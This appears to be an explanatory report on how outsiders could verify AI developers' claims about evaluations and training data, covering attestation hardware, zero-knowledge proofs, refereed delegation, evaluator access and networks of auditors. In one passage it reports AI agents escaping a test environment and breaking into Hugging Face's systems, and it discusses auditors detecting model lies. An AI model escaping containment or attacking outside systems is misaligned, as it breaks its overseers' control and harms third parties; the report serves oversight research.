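Even a perfect attestation can't make up for a poor test. If the auditor allows only one attempt per problem and the model scores 12%, the log will record that score accurately, even if the model could solve more of the problems with more attempts.

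*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a later pilot in which AVERI, a non-profit research institute, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. Evaluators normally have to send their prompts to the company in readable form, because companies almost never hand over the weights. The pilot used hardware attestation and let each side hide agreed parts of its code. It made outsiders less dependent on Google, but Google was still part of the chain they had to trust.

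### Tang's three steps

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a broader scheme in 2026. It borrows from reproducible builds, where every component of a program has a hash. AI models have no such identity, so the "Model 4.5" people use tomorrow may differ from the one they use today. SpaceXAI had invited Tang to help release its "For You" recommendation engine, and Tang concluded that publishing the weights alone could help fraudsters and would not establish which system the company had released.

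In the first step, each released version of a model has a hash of its weights in its name, and anyone with the model can replay its answers exactly. Two testers could quickly compare hashes to check whether they had the same version. But the hash doesn't cover the filters, tools and hidden instructions around the model, all of which can change a test score. A customer also can't hash weights that stay on Calder's servers, and most services aren't set up for exact replay.

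The second step is to run the safety tests inside a trusted execution environment that records complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs. This would prevent Calder from editing a transcript afterwards or leaving out an embarrassing answer. Calder could still discard whole runs, so the scheme also needs test plans logged in advance. Publishing the full transcripts would be unwise because they will reveal the test questions, and those from a successful hacking test may contain working attacks. A few approved testers could read the transcripts first, with only the hashes made public.

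Third, Calder puts the exact model it tested into escrow and commits to a schedule for releasing it, for instance once public models surpass it on every risk that people track. Anyone could then check the hash and rerun the tests. Knowing this might discourage Calder from lying today.

This last step is the most powerful because it eventually makes the claim as checkable as a Debian package, but it also has the most practical problems. The release may come years after the clinic has relied on the score. Somebody has to guard the weights in the meantime and decide when public models have caught up, and Calder would want to delay that decision. The later results may also be hard to interpret. If testers get 40% with better tools in 2029, Wren was more dangerous than people thought, but Calder may still have reported its own 12% honestly.

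Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs during the wait, since they can show that a particular model produced particular outputs without revealing the model. But a hacking test may involve thousands of long answers, and proving one run of a small model has taken minutes. For now, Calder could probably prove only a random sample of the answers.

### When a rival does the testing

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of how often models make up facts.

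Rivals have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, which makes them a good source of counterexamples. They also have a reason to exaggerate, so others need to check their evidence. Two companies that test each other regularly might go easy on each other because each expects the same in return. In this case each company used its own tests, so the exercise produced two sets of findings, neither confirmed by a second tester.

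### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has gone much further inside a company. From August to October 2026 it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It runs on donations, which avoids one of the conflicts that undermined Gujarat's auditors.

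METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the benchmark evidence gave a figure of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR based its estimate on internal data and what staff told it. It did not test the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

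Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

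Companies do not always redact this much. METR ran an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The topics may explain some of the difference, since details of what makes research faster are more useful to a competitor than details of that risk.

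METR's access still let it learn something the public could not have found. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

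The public sentence was not strictly false, and no signature or secure hardware would have flagged it. Someone had to compare it with the evidence behind it. A second reader can also spot a weak argument without rerunning any evaluations. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

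However, METR is only one attester. If three more groups endorsed its conclusion after reading only the redacted version, they would add almost nothing, because they would need METR's access to check the missing evidence. An easier but partial remedy would be for Anthropic to log hashes of the redacted passages and release the passages once they were no longer commercially sensitive. This would at least prevent anyone from rewriting them unnoticed in the meantime.

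### Who controls access

Few evaluators get as much access as METR did. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

Outside investigations of AI incidents can be very narrow. In 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public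 information from their report.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, with the same access as employees. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, replied with an open letter setting out conditions. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), evaluators would need the same systems, data and tools as a company's own assessors, direct contact with its board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. The forum also asks each company to admit evaluators with different perspectives and specialities, which should make them less likely to fail in the same way.

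Vennavally-Rao's *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (2026) reports that more than 100 experts signed the letter. One of them, the former Anthropic researcher David Duvenaud, added that evaluators must not be politically captured. Governments can also pressure evaluators. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

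Freedom to publish has been the hardest condition to settle. Anthropic's chief executive said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended redactions that protect confidential information.

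The companies have reason to worry that an evaluator who sees how one lab trains its models could take that knowledge to a competitor. But another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect may be the information that shows how risky a model is. The measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. The second measure would make a network harder to build, because few groups can do this work and a group confined to one lab couldn't compare two companies' models from the inside under the same conditions.

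How much access evaluators need depends on the claim. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model's internal activity they saw, how many questions they could ask, and how large they were. In the first experiment, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. Asking more questions helped a good deal if the auditor was large enough, but seeing inside the model helped little. Outsiders who can question a model but not see inside it could therefore vouch for a claim like this.

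In the second experiment, a developer sometimes cheated by answering a question with the model's response to a different one, chosen to look plausible. Auditors who saw only the final answers did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50, however many questions they asked. Seeing the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and seeing all its internal layers added about 0.11 more. The models were tiny, with five inputs, so the exact figures won't carry over to a model like Wren, but the basic difficulty should, because a plausible answer doesn't reveal which question produced it.

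In the third experiment, the auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors with access to one internal layer and 100 examples reached an AUC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 examples and no internal access. With one layer and 3,000 examples, they reached 0.98. More layers added almost nothing, so a company could offer evaluators a useful view of a model without revealing all of it. But auditors with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. On some of the new kinds, auditors did worse when they saw more of the model.

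## Vouching for training claims

Calder also says it did not train Wren on patient records leaked from a hospital. Outsiders with access can test a finished model as often as they like, but training happens once and in private. Afterwards, only the weights and whatever records Calder kept remain.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a developer could sign at the end of a training run: the dataset versions, the code, the installed software, the settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. Calder can support each of these positive claims by producing a record and tying it to the hash of the finished weights.

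Negative claims, such as "we did not use the patient records" and "we did no further training", are harder to support because a single entry left out of the records could disprove them. Calder therefore has to show that its records are complete. Calder might also make a claim about process, for example that it filtered instructions for building weapons out of the training data. A record can show that the filter ran, but someone still has to test whether it caught much.

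### Proving that an item is absent

Calder can commit to a dataset by publishing a single hash, the root of a Merkle tree like the ones in certificate logs. It can then prove that an item is in the dataset without revealing the rest. Meiklejohn and colleagues give every possible item exactly one place in the tree, so Calder can prove that an item is absent by showing that its place is empty.

Suppose the places are three-digit binary numbers and Calder's four records are at 001, 010, 100 and 111. The hospital asks about a record whose place is 110. Calder shows the hospital the branch for places starting with 1, which holds only 100 and 111, and the hash of the other half of the tree. The hospital computes the root from these. If it matches the published root, place 110 is empty and the record is not in the committed dataset. Real places are so long that two records practically never share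 one.

Calder computes each entry's place with a secret key, in a way that lets it prove the result is correct. Outsiders therefore can't work out the places themselves to test guesses about the data. Calder also hashes each entry with a random number, so the neighbouring entries in a proof reveal nothing about their contents. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and producing or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

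Like any check based on hashes, the proof covers only exact copies. It also depends on the size of an entry, which can be a single record or a whole dataset. If Calder entered a large collection of web pages as one item, it could correctly prove that the hospital's record was not an entry even though the collection contained it.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed statements that runs from the training data to the weights, the deployed service and each answer. Each statement contains the hash of the one before, so the clinic could start from its one-page summary and work back to a dataset. But the proposal includes only proofs that an item is present, and none that an item is absent. The developer's own system would also fill in and sign the sample statement's fields for whether all the data is licensed and how many suspicious documents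 the developer found. Sharif submitted the proposal to the IETF in March 2026 as an individual draft that expires on 2 October.

A more basic problem is that Calder could commit to a clean dataset, train Wren on that dataset plus the patient records, and then give a valid proof that the records are not in the commitment. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show which data the developer actually used. To close the gap, they suggest showing the training to a trusted regulator, using zero-knowledge proofs, or training in secure hardware.

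### Checkpoints as evidence

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) was an early attempt to link a model to its training. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the results. To save work, the verifier repeats only the stretches in which the weights changed most. The method relies on training being hard to run backwards. Someone who had stolen the finished weights would have to invent a believable series of checkpoints leading up to them, which was supposed to take as much computation as honest training.

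Forging a proof-of-learning turned out to take less computation than training the model. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had worked on the original method, cite a counterexample to the argument that forgery would take at least as much, and describe further weaknesses. They conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works. Part of the difficulty is that honest repeats of the same training differ slightly, so the verifier has to accept near matches, which a forger can exploit.

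In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, in which the verifier also checks whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. This requires the entire dataset, which many developers would refuse to hand over. In *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues consider both methods narrow and lacking in rigorous guarantees, and think they may suit only low-value tasks. Memorisation is also better evidence that a model was trained on particular data than that it was trained on nothing else.

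### Proving every training step

A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids near matches. In each training step, the model makes predictions, and the software works out how to change each weight to improve them, then updates the weights. The developer commits to the data and weights, writes all this arithmetic as equations, and proves that every equation holds.

A complete proof would link the finished weights to the committed dataset, so proofs of absence would apply to the data the developer actually used. Allen and colleagues describe such a system, ZkAudit. The developer first proves that the committed weights resulted from training on the committed data. Auditors can later request the result of any computation on the weights and data, which could include checking whether a given patient's record is in the dataset.

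The obstacle is cost:

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Eight-layer network | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| ZkAudit | Image classifier | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| zkLoRA | Language models, fine-tuning only | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds |

The first figure comes from *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects the next two, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the last. The systems use different hardware and networks, so the times don't show which proof method is fastest.

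The jump to billions of parameters is less impressive than it looks, because *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves only low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Calder could use it to prove what data it fine-tuned Wren on, but the original weights might already have been trained on the patient records. Proving a thousand fine-tuning steps would take 34 to 69 hours, roughly a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning itself. Xia and colleagues also list a newer system that takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step on two to four chips and can combine the proofs for a whole run into one.

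Memory is also a limit. Xia and colleagues needed about 45 gigabytes to prove a step for a 13-billion-parameter model on long inputs, more than a 40-gigabyte chip can hold. The proof took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte chip.

Some proofs cover a process instead of the full training. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the model, by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. A system called VeriDP proves that the developer did both at every step. This would protect patients to some degree even if their records were in the data, because the model could reveal little about any one of them. But VeriDP has only handled models with up to 11.2 million parameters.

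In Liang and colleagues' design, the developer proves how the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. An auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts a text, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after that, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long training took. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, though they added up timings of the main operations and did not time a complete proof.

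This is closer to a verifiable evaluation than to a proof of training, as the paper's title calls it. It could still give the hospital some evidence. If Wren predicts a leaked record unusually well, it has probably memorised the record. An ordinary score wouldn't clear Calder, because models don't memorise everything they are trained on. The hospital would also have to reveal the record to both Calder and the auditor.

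### Hardware that records a run

Secure hardware requires far less computation than a proof. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) runs each stage of a model's development in a trusted execution environment. The software hashes each stage's inputs and outputs, and signs the hashes together with a description of the machine and code. Each signed record includes the hash of the record for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning and training to the original data. The records go into a transparency log built on Sigstore's.

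If the hardware is sound, such a record shows that particular weights came from a particular dataset, which Meiklejohn and colleagues' commitment does not show. The training overhead was below 8%, but Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas only by fine-tuning two models that are small by current standards. The prototype relied on Intel processors and did not fully cover the GPUs that perform most of the computation in large runs. Asad and Grunseid's tests showed that newer GPUs have narrowed this gap, at least within one machine.

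Atlas has the usual limits of secure hardware, since relying parties have to trust the chip maker and assume nobody physically attacks the machines. All three of its designers work for Intel, which makes the prototype's processors.

AICert, a 2024 project by the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, uses a simpler chip called a trusted platform module, which most servers already have. The chip stores hashes of the software as the computer starts, then ties the training code and data to the resulting weights. Unlike a trusted execution environment, it doesn't isolate the program while it runs. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) call AICert's certificates unforgeable, but also say that nobody outside the project had audited AICert and that its robustness was untested. It worked only for fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

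### Two trainers and a referee

A third option is for a second company to repeat Calder's training run with the same starting weights, data and settings. If both get the same final hash, there is no dispute. If they don't, a referee with a much smaller computer can find out who is wrong. This method is called refereed delegation.

If the run has a million steps, the referee first asks both companies for the hash of their weights after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the first difference must come later, so the referee asks about step 750,000. If they differ, it asks about step 250,000. Each answer halves the range, and since two to the 20th power is just over a million, about 20 rounds are enough to find the first step on which the companies disagree.

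Arun and colleagues' method takes fewer rounds because each company sends about 100 hashes at a time, so three rounds cover a million steps (100³). The companies save only some checkpoints during the original run, so they must rerun the disputed stretch to produce the finer ones. With 100 checkpoints, the rerun adds about 1% to the work.

A single step of a large model may still be too much for the referee to recompute, so the companies also hash the inputs and outputs of every operation within the disputed step, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If the inputs match but the outputs differ, the referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

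One honest company is enough, however many others lie, because the referee checks the disputed arithmetic. A threshold rule counts votes, so it would need an honest majority. If every company lies, though, the referee will accept a false result, and if they all report the same false hash, there will be no dispute to investigate. Arun and colleagues also warn against choosing companies that might fail together, for instance because they use the same data centre.

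The method works only if honest runs match exactly. Arun and colleagues wrote replacements for common operations that always add numbers in the same order on any chip. With these replacements, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer on one type of chip and 374% longer on an older type with less memory. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model took 126% longer. The team has made this work only on a single GPU with 32-bit numbers, while large runs use thousands of GPUs and usually lower precision.

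A different method, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, calculates at higher precision and records how some numbers were rounded. It is faster, but the record took 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which would come to 18 terabytes over a million steps.

### What a repeat would cost

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. The table assumes a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour:

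| Training run | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 42,000 | $83,000 |
| 32 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 800,000 | $1.6 million |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 25 million | $50 million |
| Ten times the computing of the row above | 250 million | $500 million |

Companies rarely publish enough for others to estimate how much computing went into training their newest models, so suppose Wren belongs in the last row. Repeating its training in three months would take about 116,000 chips. The rule also leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, which would require more computing.

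If the slowdowns of 67% and 126% applied to a run this large, the original and the repeat would together cost $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A zero-knowledge proof at a thousand times the cost of training would come to $500 billion.

A few AI developers, the largest cloud companies and some governments could afford to repeat the training run, but universities and non-profit evaluators could not. Most of those companies are Calder's competitors, suppliers or investors, and whoever repeated the run would need all of Calder's code and training data. Because of cost and secrecy, a model like Wren would have very few possible attesters, and few of those would be independent.

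Repeating a random sample of the run would be cheaper. Suppose Calder saves 10,000 checkpoints and uses the patient records in only ten of the stretches between them. If a checker repeats a share s of the stretches, the chance of including at least one of the ten is about

1 − (1 − s)¹⁰

Repeating 1% of the run would cost $5 million, not counting any slowdown, and catch Calder about 10% of the time. Repeating 10% would catch it 65% of the time. Sampling works much better against a developer that cheated throughout, for example by using a different dataset for the whole run. It is poorly suited to the hospital's question, because training on a small set of records takes very little time.

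### Open models and shared training

Independent attesters have much better prospects with fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all of these for its OLMo models, along with checkpoints. The largest version of OLMo 2, from 2025, matches the second row of the table, so repeating its training would cost a couple of million dollars. Anyone can also search the published data for a patient record without a cryptographic proof.

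Openness alone doesn't prove that the weights came from the published data, but outsiders could share the work of checking. If the developer published 1,000 checkpoints for a run of this size, repeating the training from one checkpoint to the next would take about 800 chip-hours and cost $1,600. A thousand university groups could check the whole run by each repeating one stretch. Unless their operations gave identical results across many chips, they would have to accept near matches, as the verifiers in proof-of-learning did.

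In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers to the same run. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model the size of the one in the first row, on machines spread over three continents. Each contributor could sign a record of its own part, so no company would be the only witness to the training. But a dishonest contributor could submit false results, so someone has to check each contributor's work.

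Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at the decentralised computing company Gensyn, suggest refereed delegation for this, with a program on a blockchain as the referee. Ethereum, the best-known candidate, has no built-in support for the kind of arithmetic AI models use, a problem the researchers leave to future work. By the estimates above, INTELLECT-1 also needed only about one six-thousandth of the computing assumed for Wren.

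### Undisclosed runs

If a second company repeats Wren's training and gets the same hash, the released model can't include any secret training that Calder did afterwards, because that would have changed the weights. Calder could still have secretly trained the model beforehand if the run started from existing weights. It could rule this out by starting from random weights generated from a public number.

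The patient records could also have reached Wren through another model. Calder might train a private model on the records, have it write thousands of realistic medical notes and add those to Wren's dataset. The repeat would succeed, and Calder could prove that none of the original records were in the data. To rule this out, someone would have to trace the training of every model that produced text for Wren, and of every model that produced text for those models.

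Calder might also claim that it has trained no other model as capable as Wren. No record of Wren's own training can support that. Atlas, for example, records only the work that passes through its software. Aguirre and Millet expect competition to give developers many reasons to under-report how much training goes into a model, even if they aren't malicious.

An inspector could instead try to account for all of Calder's computing. If Calder has 200,000 chips, they provide about 1.75 billion chip-hours a year. A second run the size of Wren's would use 14% of that, which would be hard to hide from an inspector who could see how busy the chips were, unless Calder rented other chips elsewhere. Fine-tuning a model on the patient records might take 300 chip-hours, less than a millionth of the total.

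Evidence of such a small training run would more likely come from an employee, or from a model that repeats a patient's record word for word. A dataset commitment can't prevent the deception, but it would be useful once that evidence appeared, because Calder would already have signed a statement of what it trained Wren on and could not quietly add the records afterwards.

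## Can a network of attesters replace a central authority?

A network of attesters would replace a central authority if the clinic could decide whether to believe Calder without any one body having the final word. The argument that it could has five premises:

1. A single issuer can fail without anyone noticing.
2. Several parties can check a claim without relying on whoever made it.
3. Those parties fail independently enough that they will rarely all be wrong together.
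4. People can tell real attesters from fake ones without a central list.
5. People who rely on the claim notice when attesters disagree, and act on it.

The first premise is a reason to want a network. The network works only if the other four hold too.

### Failing without notice

DigiNotar is good evidence for the first premise, since nobody noticed its rogue Google certificate for weeks.

But networks can also fail unnoticed. The false certificates for 1.1.1.1 sat in public logs for more than eighteen months, and rebuilders would have confirmed the backdoored versions of xz. Defenders of a single authority can add that somebody could supervise it. In the United States, for example, a non-profit called the PCAOB oversees the firms that audit public companies' accounts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with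 the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

A supervisor that checks a central authority's work is a second attester, so defending the authority by pointing to its supervisor means accepting that one party isn't enough. That is true, but it's a better reason to add a check than to remove the issuer. Certificate Transparency, for example, only added a check on certificate authorities, which still sign every certificate.

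### Checking without the company's help

The second premise is true of Debian packages and fully open models, because anyone can repeat the work from public inputs. It is mostly false for a closed model like Wren. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments use only public information and products. Companies that give evaluators more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These companies can influence what evaluators examine, when they examine it, and what they publish.

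One paper proposes that private organisations with deep access to confidential information audit whole companies, with four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more and depend less on the company's statements. At level 4, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even the best auditors today have to take some things on the company's word. Many of the paper's writers work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in the demand for audits, which makes their admission of audits' current limits more credible.

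A law could compel developers to give verifiers access. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require the largest developers to give a licensed verifier access to unredacted records and systems, and to let it interview staff, on request. Refusal could cost up to $1 million a day. This would make the second premise much closer to true for a few verifiers, but only because a central authority had forced developers to give them access.

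Vincent's proposal, published in Data Leverage in April 2026, would draw on the independent knowledge of people who help make and test a model. It describes four kinds of attestation. A doctor might attest to having written a textbook chapter and agreed to its use in training, or to having reviewed 100 of a model's answers. A company might attest that an answer came from a particular model, and a programmer might attest that a particular model helped build an app. Shared formats would let people link these records, so the clinic could trace a summary to the doctors who tested the model behind it.

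This could partly fill a gap in model signing, where outsiders reading a log usually can't recognise a false entry. If Calder claimed that a named doctor had reviewed Wren's answers, the doctor would know whether that was true, much as a website's owner knows which certificates it requested. But participants can vouch only for what they did. The doctor who supplied a chapter doesn't know whether Calder trained Wren on it, no contributor can attest that Calder left the leaked patient records out of the training data, and the record of where an answer came from is still Calder's own statement.

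### Ties between evaluators and labs

The third premise requires attesters to share few causes of error, but not to be completely independent. In the earlier example, half of each attester's errors had a common cause, so no number of attesters could bring the majority's error rate below 5%.

In September 2026, METR faced doubts about its independence after it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics pointed to evaluators' ties to the companies they would police and to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worked on AI risk. One of the lead investigators was married to a safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to join METR. METR said that it takes no funding from the leading labs and that the board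 appointment came after the investigation ended.

The problem extends beyond METR. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, adds that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free and take money from funders concerned with existential risk.

These ties could cause two opposite errors. Friendship with a lab might make an evaluator too lenient, while a shared conviction that AI could destroy humanity might make one too alarmed. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. These rules would help prevent leniency but would do little about shared convictions, because people with the same training and outlook can make the same mistake without any conflict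 of interest.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to judge what models can do. That is a good reason to think the evaluators are competent, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent. Recruiting evaluators from elsewhere would do more to make them so. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI complains that many evaluations measure performance but neglect other problems, such as how often a model writes insecure software. A contractor has commercial interests, but it is less likely to share METR's blind spots.

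*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wants competitors to test one another's models before release. Musk named Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with three or four big Chinese developers. If SpaceXAI and four Chinese companies took part, each model would have eight reviewers, one from each of the other companies. A Chinese model would face five American reviewers and three Chinese ones, and an American model four of each. If reviewers sided with their own country, the Chinese model would always lose a vote and the American one would always tie.

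Rivals would be more useful for finding failures that others can replay, because others can then check the failure themselves, even if the rival's motive is hostile. Curi reports that some people think the plan is unlikely because the competition is so fierce. All nine companies would also want to avoid a public backlash against AI, so rivals might still be lenient about a fault that all their models share.

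### Who keeps the list

The fourth premise is the weakest. The best argument for it is that only a few organisations, perhaps thirty, could test a model like Wren, so an insurer could check whether each has staff, an office and a record of past work. Defences such as SybilLimit could help in a larger network. But Douceur showed that a large open network can't keep out fake identities without an authority, except under unrealistic conditions, and the study of ERC-8004 flagged most reviewers as probable fakes.

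Every network in this area that works well has a list, and somebody keeps it:

| What the network vouches for | Who decides which attesters count | What someone who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | Makers of browsers and operating systems | Use a different browser or system |
| Logging of certificates | Google, for Chrome and Firefox | Use a browser with a different list |
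| Debian packages | Debian's release team, which uses one rebuilder's results to decide what ships | Choose other rebuilders, or install another system |
| Signed photographs | C2PA | Ignore the list and judge the source |

Supporters of networks can reply that such a list-keeper is much weaker than a central authority. Browser makers decide who may sign certificates, but they don't issue the certificates or check each website. Several browser makers keep lists, and the lists differ, which is why many devices never trusted Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1. A Debian user can even set up kpcyrd's tool to require confirmation from rebuilders that the release team has never used.

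This reply is right about the people who rely on a list, provided they know they can switch. It works less well for those who need to be on one. A patient can change browsers in a few minutes, but the clinic needs a certificate that nearly all its patients' browsers accept, so it can't ignore any of the main browser makers. No single company had the power to close DigiNotar, but a handful acting together did, and it went bankrupt soon after the Dutch government and most browser makers stopped trusting it.

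Insurers, hospital groups and governments could each keep a list of acceptable attesters for AI. These lists would offer a real choice only if each body drew up its own. If they all copied a federal register of licensed verifiers, they would be publishing the same central list. Even Vincent, whose proposal relies on attestations from many people, asks policymakers to approve a few shared formats and "a credible process for deciding who counts as a verifier". Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers.

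The argument can therefore assume only that people can choose among lists that different parties keep, which supports a weaker conclusion. A network could replace the body that gives verdicts on AI claims, but it would still need somebody to decide whose verdicts count.

### When attesters disagree

Browsers and Debian satisfy the fifth premise because their software enforces the checks without anyone having to read a report. A browser blocks a site whose certificate lacks timestamps, and Debian's software stops a new package that it can't reproduce.

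The clinic has nothing similar, so it might see scores of 12% and 31% without knowing that the second evaluator allowed eight attempts. Vincent's proposal explicitly assumes that consumers, insurers or regulators will sometimes care enough about verified records to change their decisions, but that assumption could easily be wrong for a busy clinic.

A few large buyers might be enough. Vincent and Brundage et al. both look to insurers and government purchasing rules, and an insurer has the money and motive to understand why two scores differ. Software could also help. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their models' risk assessments, so a hospital group's purchasing system could reject a model with fewer than, say, three confirmations.

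Dangerous capabilities are harder for a network to handle, because the people at risk may have no dealings with the company. Suppose evaluators prove that Wren can break into hospital networks. The clinic can stop using it, its insurer can refuse to cover it, and Calder may lose many customers. None of this protects another hospital from a criminal who keeps paying for Wren, and the evaluators' finding may even attract more criminals. Somebody has to be able to make Calder fix or withdraw the model.

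Miranda Bogen, who directs a governance laboratory at the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a similar point to Rubio-Licht. She said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as measurement standards, ways to report failed checks and a duty to fix any problems found.

### A standards body for advanced AI

In the July 2026 paper *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a single body to test the most capable AI systems in the United States, including his own company's. It would be modeled on FINRA, a private, industry-funded watchdog that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision.

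The body would set a threshold on a range of benchmarks, and models that exceeded it would count as frontier models. At first, companies would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would examine skills such as hacking and biology, and look for signs of deception. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

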